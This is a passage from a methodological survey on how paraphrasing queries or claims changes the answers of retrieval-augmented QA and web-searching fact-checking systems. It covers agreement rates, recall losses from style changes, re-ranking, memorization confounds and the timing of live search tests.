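| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 69.7% | 48.2% |

The model always output its most probable next word, so randomness in generation doesn't explain the disagreement. Paraphrases changed some answers even when the documents stayed the same, and running a new search lowered agreement by another 9 to 22 points. But document overlap predicted agreement between answers poorly. TriviaQA had the least overlap and the most agreement, probably because many different documents contain the same answer. A test that compared only search results would therefore overstate how much wording affects the answers users see.

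The extra instability from retrieval also varies by dataset. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), people rewrote questions for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The similarity between its new and original answers fell from 0.594 without retrieval to 0.370 with it on Natural Questions, but only from 0.585 to 0.556 on SQuAD.

Ordinary changes in style can disrupt a search. *Out of Style* (2025) reports that changing the formality of queries reduced Recall@5 by 40.41% on the search dataset MS MARCO and correct answers by 33.38%. According to Park and Zubiaga, a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues found that rewriting FEVER claims in colloquial language lowered document recall from 90.0% to 72.2%.

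A re-ranker can recover some of the loss. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) includes claims rewritten in four dialects, among them Jamaican English and Singlish. With the embedding model sentence-t5-large, ranking quality fell by 5.3 to 8.2 points in the first search, but only 1.4 to 4.6 points after re-ranking.

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the only end-to-end rewording study found for fact-checkers that search the web. In this attack study, claims reworded to mislead the systems lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%. That drop is a worst case, so it can't predict how often verdicts would flip if claims were reworded without reference to the system's answers.

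### Memory, changing search results and different evidence

A system that has memorized the verdict on a published claim may repeat it however the claim is worded, which makes the flip rate too low. Running the system on the claim without evidence can identify such cases. Testers can avoid most of the problem by using claims about events after the model's training, or invented claims if they can add matching passages to a private collection.

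Web search results can change between runs as pages appear, disappear or move in the rankings. If the tester runs all the original claims on Monday and all the reworded ones on Friday, the effect of a news story published on Wednesday could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Running the versions of each claim close together and in random order prevents most of this confusion. The original claim should be repeated as long after its first run as the reworded version is run, because a shorter gap would make the noise baseline too low.

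A fixed collection, such as the August 2019 copy of Wikipedia that Park and Zubiaga searched, removes the problem. But it can't show how a live search engine would respond to the new wording, so a test of a public service needs at least some live runs, with copies of the pages each search returned. Testing the effect of wording doesn't measure whether the system can withstand evidence planted to deceive it.

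The saved pages also help explain the flips. If searching with one wording of the Lindal claim returns only the refuting passage A and searching with another returns only the supporting passage B, the verifier is right to change its verdict. To identify such cases, people who haven't seen the verdicts can judge each set of passages. If both verdicts fit their passages, changing the verifier won't help, but searching with several wordings and giving the verifier all the results might. The flip should still count against the system as a whole, because a user who asked the same question in different words would have got the opposite answer.
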